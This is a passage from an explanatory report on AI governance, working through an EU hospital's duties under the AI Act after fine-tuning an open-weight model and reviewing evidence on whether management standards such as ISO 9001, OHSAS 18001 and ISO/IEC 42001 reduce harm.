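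### A hospital with a modified open-weight model

Suppose a hospital in the EU downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, which took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own records and runs it on its own server. By the formula for training compute, the fine-tuning takes

6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

a twenty-thousandth of the original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model usually takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The hospital is nowhere near that line, and the model itself is below the threshold for systemic risk.

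The hospital's other duties depend on what it does with the model:

| Use | Main duties under the AI Act | From |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters for doctors to check | Help staff learn to use AI competently | Already in force |
| Answering patients' questions in a chatbot | Tell patients that they are talking to software | August 2026 |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency, with a system the hospital built | Manage risks, test the system, keep logs, provide human oversight and run a quality management system | 2 December 2027 |

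The emergency system is high-risk because of its purpose. Because the hospital built it, it must meet both the provider's and the user's duties, and it could follow EN 18286 for quality management. If it had bought the system, the supplier would have most of these duties, while the hospital would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch for problems. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already in use before December 2027 until someone significantly changes its design, so a hospital could avoid much of the work by putting its system into use before then.

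If a supplier used the same model in a diagnostic device that needs an outside safety assessment, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2028, on top of existing medical device law. Deciding which systems are high-risk can be difficult, and the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Other duties don't depend on the AI Act's categories. The hospital must protect patients' data and report breaches, and it can be liable for negligent treatment whether or not a doctor used AI. With no developer monitoring the model, the hospital would have to run its own tests to discover whether the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals or made it worse at recognising a rare illness.

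### Whether certification makes anyone safer

No study appears to have compared accidents at organisations that hold an AI certificate with accidents at similar organisations that don't. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and nobody keeps the consistent count of AI failures that such a comparison would need. There is also no good evidence yet that signing the European code reduces harm.

Evidence about older standards is mixed. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly a thousand Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found a stronger effect for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. Certified workplaces had about 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses afterwards, even after adjusting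 for safer workplaces being more likely to seek certification. The British government reports that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance, but careful companies are probably more likely to get the certificate.

These results give some support to critics who call management standards paperwork. A hospital could carefully document how it approved a bad tool and still pass an audit. The results also suggest that a standard does more good when it targets a particular danger. If AI is similar, a standard that restricts what agents can access should prevent more harm than a general requirement to have an AI policy. Documentation still has some value after an accident, because an investigator can see who approved the tool and which tests it went through.

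Standards can protect the targets of attacks even though, as critics can also point out, criminals don't seek certification. No standard will stop someone from running a modified model to attack a hospital, but the NCSC's findings on the autumn attacks suggest that the hospital can make the attack fail by following a security standard.

### When a tenth of the compute is enough

Most standards govern a practice, such as how a hospital tests a tool or how a software company controls its agents' access, while the European high-risk rules apply according to what a system is used for. If training the hospital's model took a tenth of the compute, the hospital would have the same duties for the emergency system. But more hospitals and small suppliers would build such systems, and many would become providers for the first time, with little experience of quality management. They would need cheap,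 specific guidance, and certifiers and national authorities would have many more organisations to check.

The code's safety chapter is more fragile because it relies on the compute threshold. If a model fell below the threshold, its developer would have little more than documentation and copyright duties. The minimum safety standards promised under the White House Accord cover only the companies that signed it.

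Standards work only when organisations cooperate, and organisations usually cooperate because someone else insists. A hospital can refuse to buy from a supplier that has no certificate, and an insurer can refuse to cover a hospital that never installs updates. This pressure doesn't depend on there being few AI developers, but it has no effect on someone who publishes an altered model anonymously and wants neither customers nor insurance.
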